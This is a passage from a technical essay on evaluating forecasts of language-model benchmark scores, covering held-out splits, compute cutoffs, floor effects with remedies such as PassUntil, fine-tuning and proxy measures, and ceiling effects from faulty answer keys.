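Averaging over a sweep of cutoffs also includes the easy ones. For the arithmetic tasks, roughly half of Ruan and colleagues' sweep by compute lies at or above the default cutoff. In their main test of these tasks, they had lowered the cutoff to a quarter of the default, because the default made the tasks trivial to predict. Easy cutoffs make every method look better without changing the ranking much. Suppose one method has a mean squared error of 0.1 in the harder half of a sweep and another has 0.05, while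 both have 0.0001 in the easier half. Their averages are about 0.05 and 0.025. The second method's error is still half the first's, but both averages are about half the errors at the harder cutoffs.

The hardest cutoffs largely determine the ranking because their errors are so much larger, and some of them may be impossible, as 10²¹ is on the invented task. The last, easiest steps of the sweep test only three or four models, so their error depends heavily on which models happen to be the largest.

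Reading the error at each cutoff, which Ruan and colleagues plot, is better than relying on the area alone. A study could make this plot much more useful by listing how many fitting models and how many held-out models score in the transition range at each cutoff. Readers could then ignore the parts of the sweep where either number is close to zero.

### Higher cutoffs for harder benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues made the opposite adjustment for GPQA and MATH, which are much harder than the arithmetic tasks. At the usual cutoff, too few of the models used for fitting scored above the floor, so the researchers raised the cutoff to include more that did. For BIG-Bench Hard, they appear to have kept the default.

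Ruan and colleagues say that GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard needed a larger cutoff than the default of 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs, but the preprint and the published version both give smaller cutoffs of 16.8 × 10²¹, 25.2 × 10²¹ and 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, respectively. The exact cutoffs are therefore uncertain.

The exponent is probably a misprint for 10²². The cutoffs would then be two times, three times and equal to the default, and each would match the compute of a model in the collection: Qwen1.5-7B (1.68 × 10²³), Gemma-7B (2.52 × 10²³) and Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²²). The printed exponent would make little sense for such hard benchmarks. Only 23 of the original 77 models have 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs or less, and all but two of them score close to chance on MMLU, which is easier than GPQA. Anyone reproducing the test should confirm the values in the code that Ruan and colleagues released.

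With these cutoffs, forecasts from the components were more accurate than forecasts from compute on all three benchmarks, with mean squared errors of 0.0008 against 0.0023 on GPQA, 0.0022 against 0.013 on MATH, and 0.0015 against 0.027 on BIG-Bench Hard. The GPQA errors are small partly because the scores are small. After correction for chance, even the best models in the test reached only about a quarter of the way up the scale, so the test doesn't measure how well the method would forecast the rest of the curve.

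A higher cutoff also leaves fewer held-out models. In the original collection, 28 models of known compute lie above the default cutoff, but only 16 lie above 2.52 × 10²³. This loss mattered less to Ruan and colleagues than it would to most researchers, because they had added newly released models to the test. A researcher with a smaller collection may have to choose between a poor fit and a test on only a few models.

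### Holding out the highest scores

Developers of closed models such as GPT-4 usually do not publish their training compute, so researchers cannot use a compute cutoff to decide whether to hold these models out. On AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that a model completes over many steps, Ruan and colleagues instead held out the 10% of models with the highest scores. These were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The models used to fit the forecast all scored more than 10 percentage points lower than the held-out models.

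Splitting models by score guarantees that the method has to forecast scores higher than any it was fitted to. A compute cutoff does not guarantee this, because some small models are unusually strong. In the sweeps on emergent tasks, splitting by score roughly doubled the components' error area on three of the four tasks and lowered it on the fourth, Persian question answering.

The main weakness of the agent tests is their small size. On AgentBoard, the forecast for GPT-4 was off by about 14 percentage points with one component, 4 with two, 6 with three and 13 with four. Ruan and colleagues used three throughout because that number worked best across most of their experiments, so they did not pick the number that gave the best result on AgentBoard. But one held-out model cannot show whether two components are better than four for this kind of task.

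Splitting models by the score being forecast also introduces a bias. Suppose two models have a true score of 0.70 on a benchmark of 100 questions, but one happens to get 74 right and the other 66. If the cutoff is 70 correct answers, the lucky model goes into the test set and the unlucky one into the fitting data. The forecasts will then tend to be too low, even if the method is sound. The bias is small on large benchmarks, but it matters when the best models are close together.

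A researcher can avoid this bias by ranking the models on other benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues found that their first component, roughly an average of standard benchmark scores, could be used to compare models across at least five orders of magnitude in compute. Holding out the models that rank highest on that component would also work for closed models, if someone has tested them on the standard benchmarks and those benchmarks don't include the task to be forecast.

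Splitting by score suits a researcher who has no usable compute figures and wants to know whether weak models' scores can predict those of much stronger models. It does not prevent ceiling effects. If the top 10% of models all score 99%, a constant forecast of 99% will be accurate for them however the researcher chose them.

### Holding out families and tasks

A compute cutoff often puts a family's small models in the fitting set and its large ones in the test set. At Ruan and colleagues' default cutoff, 17 of the 30 held-out models come from families with smaller models in the fitting set. The other 13 come from six families with no fitting models, such as Yi and Llama-3. Reporting the error separately for these two groups would be useful, because forecasting a larger version of a known model is a different problem from forecasting a new developer's model.

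Ye and colleagues tested this second kind of forecast more directly. Each of their BIG-bench results has a model family, a number of parameters, a task and a number of worked examples in the prompt. They made the test harder in stages:

- In the easiest version, they held out individual results at random. The fitting data could then include the same model's scores on the same task with one and three worked examples, which makes the score with two examples easy to guess.
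- Next, they held out all the results for a given model on a given task, whatever the number of examples. In a variant, they held out every model size in a family for a given task and number of examples.
- They then held out all of a family's results on a task, for every model size and number of examples.
- In the hardest version, they chose a group of families and a group of tasks, and held out every result that combined the two.

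Explained variation fell from 95% on the easiest split to 86% on the hardest. The choice of split also affected how the methods compared. A small neural network and a method built from many decision trees did about equally well on the random split, but the neural network lost less accuracy as the splits became harder.

Random splits can make sudden jumps look predictable. One of the five most predictable tasks in the easiest version was a modified arithmetic task on which scores jump once models are large enough. Ye and colleagues suggest that their method had learned about the jump from similar models, or from the same models given a different number of examples. A compute cutoff below the jump would have removed that information. In the version that held out a model family's results on a task, the method tended to overestimate scores and sometimes forecast jumps that did not happen.

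Even in the hardest version, each held-out family appears in the fitting data with other tasks, and each held-out task appears with other families. The test therefore suits a developer who has run a new family on some tasks and wants to estimate its scores on the rest. Ye and colleagues describe these settings as interpolation and treat forecasts for larger models as a separate problem. Their method's 86% doesn't measure how well it would forecast a model with ten times the compute of any in the data.

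The number of families also limits this kind of test. Ye and colleagues had six families, three of which were variants of Google's BIG-G with similar training. Holding out one variant while the other two stay in the fitting data is a much weaker test than holding out an unrelated family.

### Holding out later releases

Forecasters usually want to know about unreleased models, so a split by release date seems the most natural choice. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* divides the models on a public leaderboard into four periods. The first runs to the end of June 2024, and the other three are the quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. It fits a curve to each period but the last and tests it on the next, which gives three tests per benchmark.

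The curve estimates the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute stay at or below after fine-tuning and other additional training. It does not forecast each new model's score. The test covered only the range of compute that both periods shared, to avoid extrapolation. It shows whether the relationship between compute and the best attainable scores stays the same as training methods improve. That relationship held fairly steady on most benchmarks but shifted upwards on competition mathematics. The test does not show whether the curve holds beyond the largest model used to fit it.

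This restriction makes ceiling and floor effects easier to miss. If every model in the shared range scores near the ceiling in both periods, the old curve will fit the new models even if it would predict poorly for a larger model or a harder task. A researcher who splits by date should count how many models in each period fall in the transition range, as with a compute cutoff.

Splitting models by release date can also put closely related models in both the fitting and test periods, because many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. For models released after the leaderboard closed in March 2025, *Prescriptive Scaling* plots those built on families already in the leaderboard separately from those built on new families. Other studies that split by date could do the same.

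A date split is most convincing when the forecasts are public before the models exist. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024, committed to checking them after four months, and then tested them on 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B, which has more training compute than any model in their original collection. The GSM8K forecasts for models that did not write out their reasoning were "a bit off" but still followed the general trend and were more accurate than forecasts from compute. This procedure prevents the test scores from influencing the choice of cutoff, filter or method. However, the researcher has to wait for the results and cannot prevent the new models from scoring at the ceiling.

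### A rule for choosing the cutoff in advance

If the purpose is to test extrapolation to stronger models, a compute cutoff is usually the best split when the compute figures are available. The researcher can choose it without seeing any held-out score by uncovering the scores one at a time, from the model with the least compute upwards. The recommendation is to stop as soon as the scores meet both of these conditions:

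1. At least as many fitting models score in the transition range as the method has numbers to estimate. That means two for a logistic curve with a known floor and ceiling, and four for a forecast from three components.
2. Those models come from at least three families, if the collection includes several developers.

All models above that cutoff are then held out. Choosing the lowest suitable cutoff leaves as much of the curve as possible for the test. The first condition sets only a minimum number of models, and a method will usually need more when the scores are noisy.

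On a large benchmark with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, leaving the top and bottom tenths out of the transition range, as before, excludes some useful models. It is reasonable there to count any model with at least ten right and ten wrong answers instead. On the invented task, where the second condition does not apply, the rule gives a cutoff of 10²² with 100 questions per model and 3.2 × 10²¹ with 1,000.

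Ruan and colleagues' data show why the second condition is needed. On MMLU, the first four models to score above 32.5% are two from the Phi family and two from the Qwen1.5 family. Both families do far better than most others with the same compute, so a curve fitted to them would describe very few of the remaining models. The first model from a third family to pass 32.5% is Llama-7B, which puts the cutoff at 4.0 × 10²² FLOPs, about half the default. That leaves 36 models for fitting and 41 for the test.

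The researcher should also set a minimum number of held-out models, such as ten, and drop the task or report it separately if the rule leaves fewer. The same applies if the largest models in the fitting set already score near the ceiling when the rule is met, because little is left to forecast. To check whether the result depends on the cutoff, the researcher can remove the next few models from the top of the fitting set, refit, and test on the same held-out models. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, but they are useful only if the researcher writes them down beforehand.

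On some benchmarks, nearly all current models are still at the floor, so the researcher will uncover every available score without meeting the first condition. No compute cutoff can then produce a useful test from those scores alone.

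## Forecasting from models that score near zero

If every available model scores near zero on a benchmark, changing the compute cutoff does not help, so the forecaster has to get more information from the same models. The forecaster can ask more questions, have a model attempt each question thousands of times, leave out the hardest problems, train the models briefly on the task, or measure something other than the share of right answers. Some of these methods still forecast the original score, but others forecast a different quantity, which the forecaster then has to convert into that score.

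### How a zero can hide progress

Exact-match scoring can hide progress, because a model that gets each token right with probability q gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability of about q^L. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the exact-match score on a five-token answer rises only from 0.001% to about 1%.

A model with a true score of 1% or 2% often scores zero on a small test. In the invented task, the second-weakest model has a true score of 0.018, so it has a 16% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. Adding questions can make a forecast possible where it had looked impossible. The table again uses the cutoff of 10²¹ FLOPs, which leaves only the two weakest models for fitting. It shows the range that should contain 95% of forecasts for the model at 10²² FLOPs, whose true score is 0.50.

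| Questions per model | Expected right answers from the two fitting models | Range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 and 1.8 | 0.0001 to 0.9999 |
| 4,000 | 10 and 72 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 40,000 | 99 and 719 | 0.39 to 0.61 |

The ranges assume that the forecaster knows the floor, the ceiling and the type of curve. A program can quickly generate 40,000 arithmetic problems, but nobody will write that many graduate-level physics questions for this purpose.

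### The arithmetic experiments of 2023

Schaeffer and colleagues used arithmetic to examine abilities said to emerge suddenly in large models. They tested four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero and then jumped as model size increased.

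They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of token insertions, deletions or changes needed to correct the answer. This distance is about L(1 − q), so it shrinks steadily as q rises. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size, with no jump.

A second experiment kept exact-match scoring but used more test questions. Every model now scored above chance on both tasks, including those that had seemed unable to do them. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula q^L implies.

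The second result is more useful to a forecaster because it keeps the original score, whereas edit distance is hard to convert back to exact match. If a model gets one token in five wrong on average, the formula gives an exact-match score of 0.8⁵, or 33%, for five-token answers. With the same error rate, the score would be 80% if the model got every token wrong in a fifth of its answers and made no mistakes in the rest, and zero if it made exactly one mistake in every answer. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true.

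### How much of emergence is measurement

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-bench and found possible emergent abilities under at most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods. Of the emergent abilities in a list another researcher had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grade, which gives credit if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. This is weaker evidence if most BIG-bench tasks use those two methods anyway, which seems likely. Google's LaMDA models provide better evidence, because their jumps in performance disappeared when the researchers replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct outcome.

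These experiments show that a scoring method can create a jump, but not that it creates all of them. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used a continuous score based on probabilities to measure performance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They still found a flat stretch followed by a rise.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that a smooth substitute for the exact-match score does not explain why that score rises suddenly, and that the exact-match score is the one people care about. A developer who needs to know when a model will write working programs learns little from a forecast that it will produce fewer wrong tokens. This objection doesn't apply to the second arithmetic experiment, which Hu and colleagues built on.

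### Sampling until an answer passes

Their method, PassUntil, gets more information from each question instead of adding questions. The model samples answers to a question, and a program checks each one, until r have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. A question with a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 10,000 attempts for each pass. Hu and colleagues limit the attempts per question, for example to 100,000, so a model that never passes any of 100 questions would make ten million attempts.

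To test the method, they trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on program code and the other on code mixed with general text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the pass rate of the largest one. Their formula is

pass rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and the data determine c and α. They fitted it first to the average pass rate on the whole test, and then to each question separately. For questions that small models almost never passed, the separate fits also used the models' loss on a reference solution.

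| Test of the 2.4-billion-parameter model | Actual pass rate | Forecast from the whole test | Forecast from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, model trained on code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, model trained on the mixture | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the code-generation forecast of 5.987%, which was off by only 0.05% of the actual value. The other seven forecasts were off by between 1.7% and 21%, and an error as small as 0.05% must be partly luck.

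The forecasts also extrapolated only a short way. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and about 2.6 times the compute, and its best score was only 6%. The test therefore shows that PassUntil can track progress near the floor, but not whether it can forecast scores in the transition range. PassUntil did beat a constant forecast. The fitted curve puts the 1.5-billion-parameter model at about 4.3% on HumanEval, so repeating that score for the largest model would have been off by 28%, compared with 9% for the whole-test forecast.

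On other tasks, the formula itself failed. Hu and colleagues tried eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five, performance accelerated relative to the formula, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues also prove that if each step of a task follows the formula and every step must succeed, performance on the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts. The need to get every token right therefore cannot explain the acceleration on those five tasks.

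Anyone using PassUntil should avoid r = 1. The estimate r/K is too high on average, especially at low pass rates. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the average estimate is about nine times the true rate with r = 1 and twice the true rate with r = 2. The bias makes weak models look better than they are and flattens the curve. With r = 2 or more, the estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) almost removes the bias.

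PassUntil only works when the floor is zero. On multiple-choice questions, repeated attempts by a weak model mostly measure guessing. Small gains above a chance-level floor are also hard to detect. When a model's score rises from 0% to 1%, about 300 questions give a 95% chance of seeing at least one right answer. A rise from 25% to 26% equals two standard errors only with about 7,500 questions.

The method also needs a cheap way to check answers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that tests of the most advanced abilities may require human experts or an outside experiment. Paying an expert to mark 10,000 attempts at each question would be too expensive. Another limit is that PassUntil estimates the score of randomly sampled answers, which can differ from a published score based on the model's single most likely answer.

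### Setting aside the hardest problems

OpenAI had already forecast performance on HumanEval over a much greater distance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts that the company registered before GPT-4 finished training, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest of the benchmark's 164 problems and divided the others into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them. It then forecast the mean logarithm of the pass rate in each group with the formula

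−(mean log pass rate) = α × compute^(−k)

where the smaller models' results determine α and k. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method only works on problems that every model used in the fit solves at least once in a large number of attempts.

OpenAI reports that its forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one it plotted, and almost as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast. The report gives no error figures and no explanation. A few unexpected failures may be the cause, since they have a large effect on a mean logarithm near its ceiling. OpenAI says that performance on individual problems sometimes gets worse with scale. In a group of 25 problems with pass rates of 99%, the mean log pass rate is −0.01. If the pass rate on one of them is only 30%, the mean falls to −0.06.

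A mean log pass rate also differs from the benchmark score. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45%. The mean of the natural logarithms is −3.5, the same as if it passed both problems 3% of the time. OpenAI's forecasts are therefore not forecasts of the 67% that GPT-4 scored on HumanEval as a whole.

Omitting the 15 problems raises the same concern as dropping tasks on which all models score at the floor. The forecast does not cover the omitted problems, which are the ones most like an ability that no current model has.

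Trends among weak models can also reverse. OpenAI gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task on which performance fell as models grew, then rose with GPT-4. Later researchers have been cautious about forecasting scores directly from compute. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) list OpenAI's forecast among the early attempts and note that the relationship between compute and scores has often been noisy.

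### Fine-tuning weak models on the task

Snell and colleagues proposed a method that also works when the floor is at chance. They fine-tuned weak models, training them further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models rose above the floor earlier than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and more training examples moved this point earlier still. The forecaster measures the shift for several amounts of data and extrapolates back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

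The method uses the loss from the model's original training as the measure of strength, and lower loss means a stronger model. For each amount of fine-tuning data, it fits a line that is flat and then rises:

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

Here B is the floor, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which scores begin to rise. A second formula describes how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

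E = k × (log D)^α + C

Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt gives the forecast.

Snell and colleagues tested this on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. They fitted the formulas to versions of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model saved at different points in training, then checked the forecasts on versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts of E were within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the value they estimated from the full set of models. To test how far ahead in compute the method could forecast the rise, they left out the stronger fitting models. It could forecast the rise up to 4.3 times the compute ahead on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA, although on GSM8K one forecast between two successful ones narrowly failed.

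The tolerance of 0.1 nats can be generous. In a forecast for Meta's Llama 2 models, Snell and colleagues treat an improvement of about 0.15 nats as equivalent to growing from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. On that scale, 0.1 nats corresponds to perhaps a two- to threefold increase in model size. The equivalent increase is smaller for small models such as OpenLLaMA, whose loss falls faster as they grow. Tests of this method should compare it with a trivial baseline that forecasts that scores will start to rise just beyond the strongest model used for fitting. This baseline passes whenever the true point is within 0.1 nats of that model.

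Snell and colleagues used their method to forecast when Llama 2 models would start to improve on APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16% of the problems. They estimated that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check this against.

The method forecasts when scores will leave the floor, but not how high they will go. Snell and colleagues chose the bent line to mark the starting point clearly, not to describe the rest of the curve. The method requires many fine-tuning runs, access to the models' parameters and some training data for the task. MMLU has no standard training set, so they fine-tuned on its test questions and evaluated on its validation questions. They warn that fine-tuning may help less on tasks that combine many skills, such as those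 for AI agents.

Another reason for caution is that the method assumes models with the same loss perform about equally well. In more recent work, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, both sets of models followed the same curve when they measured loss on C4. When they measured it on program code, the C4 models appeared to do much better at the same loss. A forecast of E may therefore not hold for a developer who uses different training data. Snell and colleagues had this problem in mind when they compared two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different data. They measured the loss of both on the same text and correctly forecast which version would rise first on MMLU.

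### The probability of the right answer

Instead of fine-tuning the models, a forecaster can measure the probability they give to the right answer. This probability can rise long before the answer becomes the model's first choice, but on multiple-choice questions it does not determine the score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why.

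Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer to a four-option question. If it divides the other 0.6 equally among the wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it gives all 0.6 to one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The probability of the right answer is the same in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of it would not determine the score.

The researchers tracked this loss of information through each step of the scoring, using five model families and a range of multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they calculated the correlation between compute and the model's score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability among everything the model could have written. The share fell to about 40% when they rescaled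 the probabilities to cover only the listed options, and fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

In the 2024 study, the Brier score followed compute no better than the rescaled probabilities did. In 2023, some of the same researchers had used the Brier score to remove jumps in LaMDA's results. Both findings can be true, since a measure can change gradually without being easy to predict for a given question.

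Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem, because a model gets a question right only if it gives the right option a higher probability than every wrong one. To forecast accuracy from probabilities, a researcher would need a separate forecast for every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, so such forecasts may be possible. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

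### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat average can also hide opposite changes on different questions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, divided MMLU's questions into ten groups by difficulty and compared 56 models on each group. They used a version of the Brier score that depends only on the correct option's share of the probability given to the listed options. As compute increased, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then rose again, while performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose. Below a certain amount of compute, these trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat. Wu and Lo found similar patterns on five BIG-bench tasks.

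One of their hard questions asks where heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the right answer, from cold to hot without external energy, an average probability of only 0.18. They gave 0.29 to the opposite, from hot to cold without external energy, apparently because they missed the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but misses the negation does worse than random guessing.

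Some of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They defined difficulty by the average result of the models below the threshold, so a question could count as easy because its answer matched a bias that weak models share. Their example of an easy question asks what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. The small models' average probabilities fall from the first option to the last (0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09), which looks more like a bias toward the first option or the largest number than knowledge of history. Performance on such questions would fall once stronger models lost the bias. Sorting the questions with one set of models and measuring the trends with another would show how much of the pattern comes from the sorting.

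Wu and Lo based a forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, on their finding. They sort the questions into three groups by difficulty and fit separate curves to the easiest and hardest groups, using only models below the threshold. They extend the curves, average them, and convert the result to accuracy using the relationship between the two measures among the same weak models. On MMLU, the method predicted the coming rise, while an S-curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the S-curve also gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration.

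However, Wu and Lo set the threshold by looking at where accuracy starts to climb, which someone making a real forecast could not yet see. They also chose the types of curve to suit the shapes they had observed, using polynomials of degree five for the easy questions and degree two for the hard ones. High-degree polynomials can swing sharply outside the range of the data. A stronger test would apply the same settings to a new benchmark with a cutoff fixed in advance. The method also covers only multiple-choice tasks for now.

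### Proxy measures from expert solutions

When a problem takes pages of reasoning, the probability a model assigns to the short final answer contains little information about its ability to solve the problem. Patel and colleagues instead give the model a complete solution by a human expert or a stronger model and measure how well it predicts each token. The model does not have to write its own answer, and even if it cannot solve the problem, it may still predict many of the right steps.

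Researchers built 80 proxy measures by combining ten basic measures, such as the rank the model gives to the token an expert wrote, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving more weight to rare ones. They then used a combination of these proxies to rank 18 models on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. On benchmarks not used to choose the combination, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual ranking, compared with 0.36 for a ranking based on loss on ordinary web text.

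The measures also picked up differences between very small models. Patel and colleagues used them to predict which of 25 training sets would produce the best one-billion-parameter model. The best measure ordered more than 85% of pairs of training sets correctly, using models trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Matching that accuracy with benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much compute.

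Forecasting an actual score is a harder test. The researchers fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 0.024, compared with 0.059 for a forecast from loss and 0.055 for one from compute.

The proxy forecast was the most accurate of the three on five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues are too generous in calling it comparable to the others on the remaining five. On the easier part of ARC, it was off by 0.049 and the forecast from loss by 0.001. On OpenBookQA, it was off by 0.069, while the error of the forecast from compute rounded to zero. Each of these numbers comes from a single model at a single point in its training, so they are weak evidence of which method is better on a particular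 benchmark.

This experiment also did not test forecasts of accuracy on the hard benchmarks, where scores near the floor are most common. On those benchmarks, Patel and colleagues forecast the proxy measures instead, with errors of about 3% of each measure's range over training. They acknowledge that they have not shown the method can forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tasks or work across models of different sizes.

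### How often a smooth loss gives a smooth score

Several of these remedies depend on a regular relationship between loss and benchmark scores. Lourie and colleagues re-examined the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' study to see how common such a relationship is. On 18 tasks, or 39%, scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores either got worse as loss improved, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or followed an S-curve.

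Lourie and colleagues judged how closely the scores followed a line, not how large the errors were on held-out models, so their result does not mean that 61% of forecasts fail. Patel and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that most such fits do not extrapolate reliably. The study counts a task with an S-shaped curve as irregular, although a forecaster with enough models in the transition range could predict it well. Conversely, a close fit among weak models does not guarantee a good forecast for strong ones.

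Floor effects probably account for some of the 28 irregular tasks, because Gadre and colleagues' models were small. Lourie and colleagues found that whether a trend appears can depend on the range of models tested. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre and colleagues' data but not in another collection of models, whose losses were closer together. CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean curve in the other collection, where the questions had a different number of options. A researcher who finds no trend should therefore try a wider range of models before concluding that the task is unpredictable.

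### Forecasting the original score or a substitute

The table shows what each remedy forecasts.

| Remedy | What it forecasts | Usable with a chance-level floor? |
|---|---|---|
| More test questions (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) | The original score | Yes, but it takes far more questions |
| PassUntil (Hu and colleagues) | The original score, for randomly sampled answers | No |
| Leaving out the hardest problems (OpenAI) | Mean log pass rate on the remaining problems | Not as designed |
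| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | The loss at which scores leave the floor | Yes |
| Grouping by difficulty (Wu and Lo) | A substitute, then converted to accuracy | Yes |
| Expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | A substitute, in some tests converted to accuracy | Yes |

A proxy is most needed when models score near zero, but that is also when it is hardest to convert to the original score. Suppose the three models used to fit a forecast have proxy values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and none of them gets any of 100 questions right. The forecaster may be able to predict accurately that the next model's proxy value will be 0.6. But the data are equally consistent with a score that starts to climb at a proxy value of 0.45 and one that stays at zero until 0.8, and predicting the proxy more accurately would not help the forecaster choose between them.

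For short answers that a program can check, PassUntil can supply the missing information by replacing the zeros with small but measurable pass rates. This is the best option when the floor is zero and attempts take little compute. Otherwise, the forecaster can use the relationship between proxy and score from similar tasks on which models already score above the floor. This assumes that the relationship also holds for the new task, which the forecaster can test by hiding the higher scores on one of the similar tasks and predicting them. The forecaster should fix the conversion from proxy to score before anyone sees the hidden scores, then compare the converted forecast with the actual benchmark score.

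## Forecasting when scores approach the maximum

When models score near a benchmark's maximum, a constant forecast usually predicts the next score well enough. Occasionally a model fails unexpectedly, as when GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group of programming problems. Forecasting how much better the next models will be requires harder questions, or more information about each answer than whether it is right.

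### The same gain on an easy and a hard benchmark

Two hypothetical benchmarks each have 200 questions and equally steep S-curves, but one is much harder. An older and a newer model have been tested on both.

| | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Older model's score | 98% | 20% |
| Newer model's score | 99% | 35% |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Standard error of the gain | 0.87 | 0.23 |
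| Gain divided by its standard error | 0.8 | 3.3 |

The gains in log-odds are nearly equal, so both benchmarks show about the same improvement. But on the easier one, the newer model makes two mistakes instead of four, a difference that could easily be luck, while on the harder one it gets 70 questions right instead of 40. The easier benchmark would need about 3,400 questions to show the gain as clearly.

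Forecasting a benchmark can still be useful when scores are near the maximum, if the failures themselves matter. For a product that handles a million requests, the difference between a success rate of 98% and one of 99% is 10,000 failures. A developer can forecast that failure rate if the test is large enough to measure it.

### Faulty answer keys and the real maximum

The log-odds in the table assume that a perfect model would score 100%. Now let the answer key be wrong on 10 of the 200 questions, and suppose that no model ever agrees with a wrong key. The real maximum is then 95%. A model that gets 188 questions right scores 94%. Measured against 100%, it has made 12 mistakes and its log-odds are ln(188/12) = 2.75. Measured against 95%, it has made only two:

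ln(score / (maximum − score)) = ln(0.94 / 0.01) = 4.54

The difference of 1.8 is about two and a half times the gain between the two models in the table. If the next model's log-odds are 2 higher, it should score 99.1% with a maximum of 100%, but 94.9% with a maximum of 95%.

In this example, the forecaster can choose between these forecasts by reading only the 12 questions the model missed, rather than checking the whole answer key. If strong models from several developers all give the same "wrong" answer to a question, the key is the first thing to suspect. This check misses faulty questions on which the models agree with the key, so it can make the corrected scores slightly too high. The forecaster should also apply every correction to the fitting models, because their scores came from the same faulty key.

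If nobody can check the questions, forecasting with several plausible maxima and reporting the range is safer than using a single guess, which may be too low. For example, a forecast with the maximum set at 95% cannot predict a later model's score of 96%.

### Why early scores rarely fix the maximum

As the choice of cutoff on the invented task showed, scores from the lower part of an S-curve rarely fix its maximum. Far below its midpoint m, a logistic curve with maximum d is nearly an exponential:

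score ≈ d × exp(k(x − m))

Halving d halves these early scores, and lowering the midpoint by ln(2)/k doubles them, so early scores fit both the original curve and the changed one. The table compares the invented task's curve, which has a maximum of 1 and a midpoint of 22, with one that has a maximum of 0.5 and a midpoint of 21.83. Both have a steepness of 4.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Score with a maximum of 1 | Score with a maximum of 0.5 |
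|---|---|---|
| 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10²¹ | 0.018 | 0.018 |
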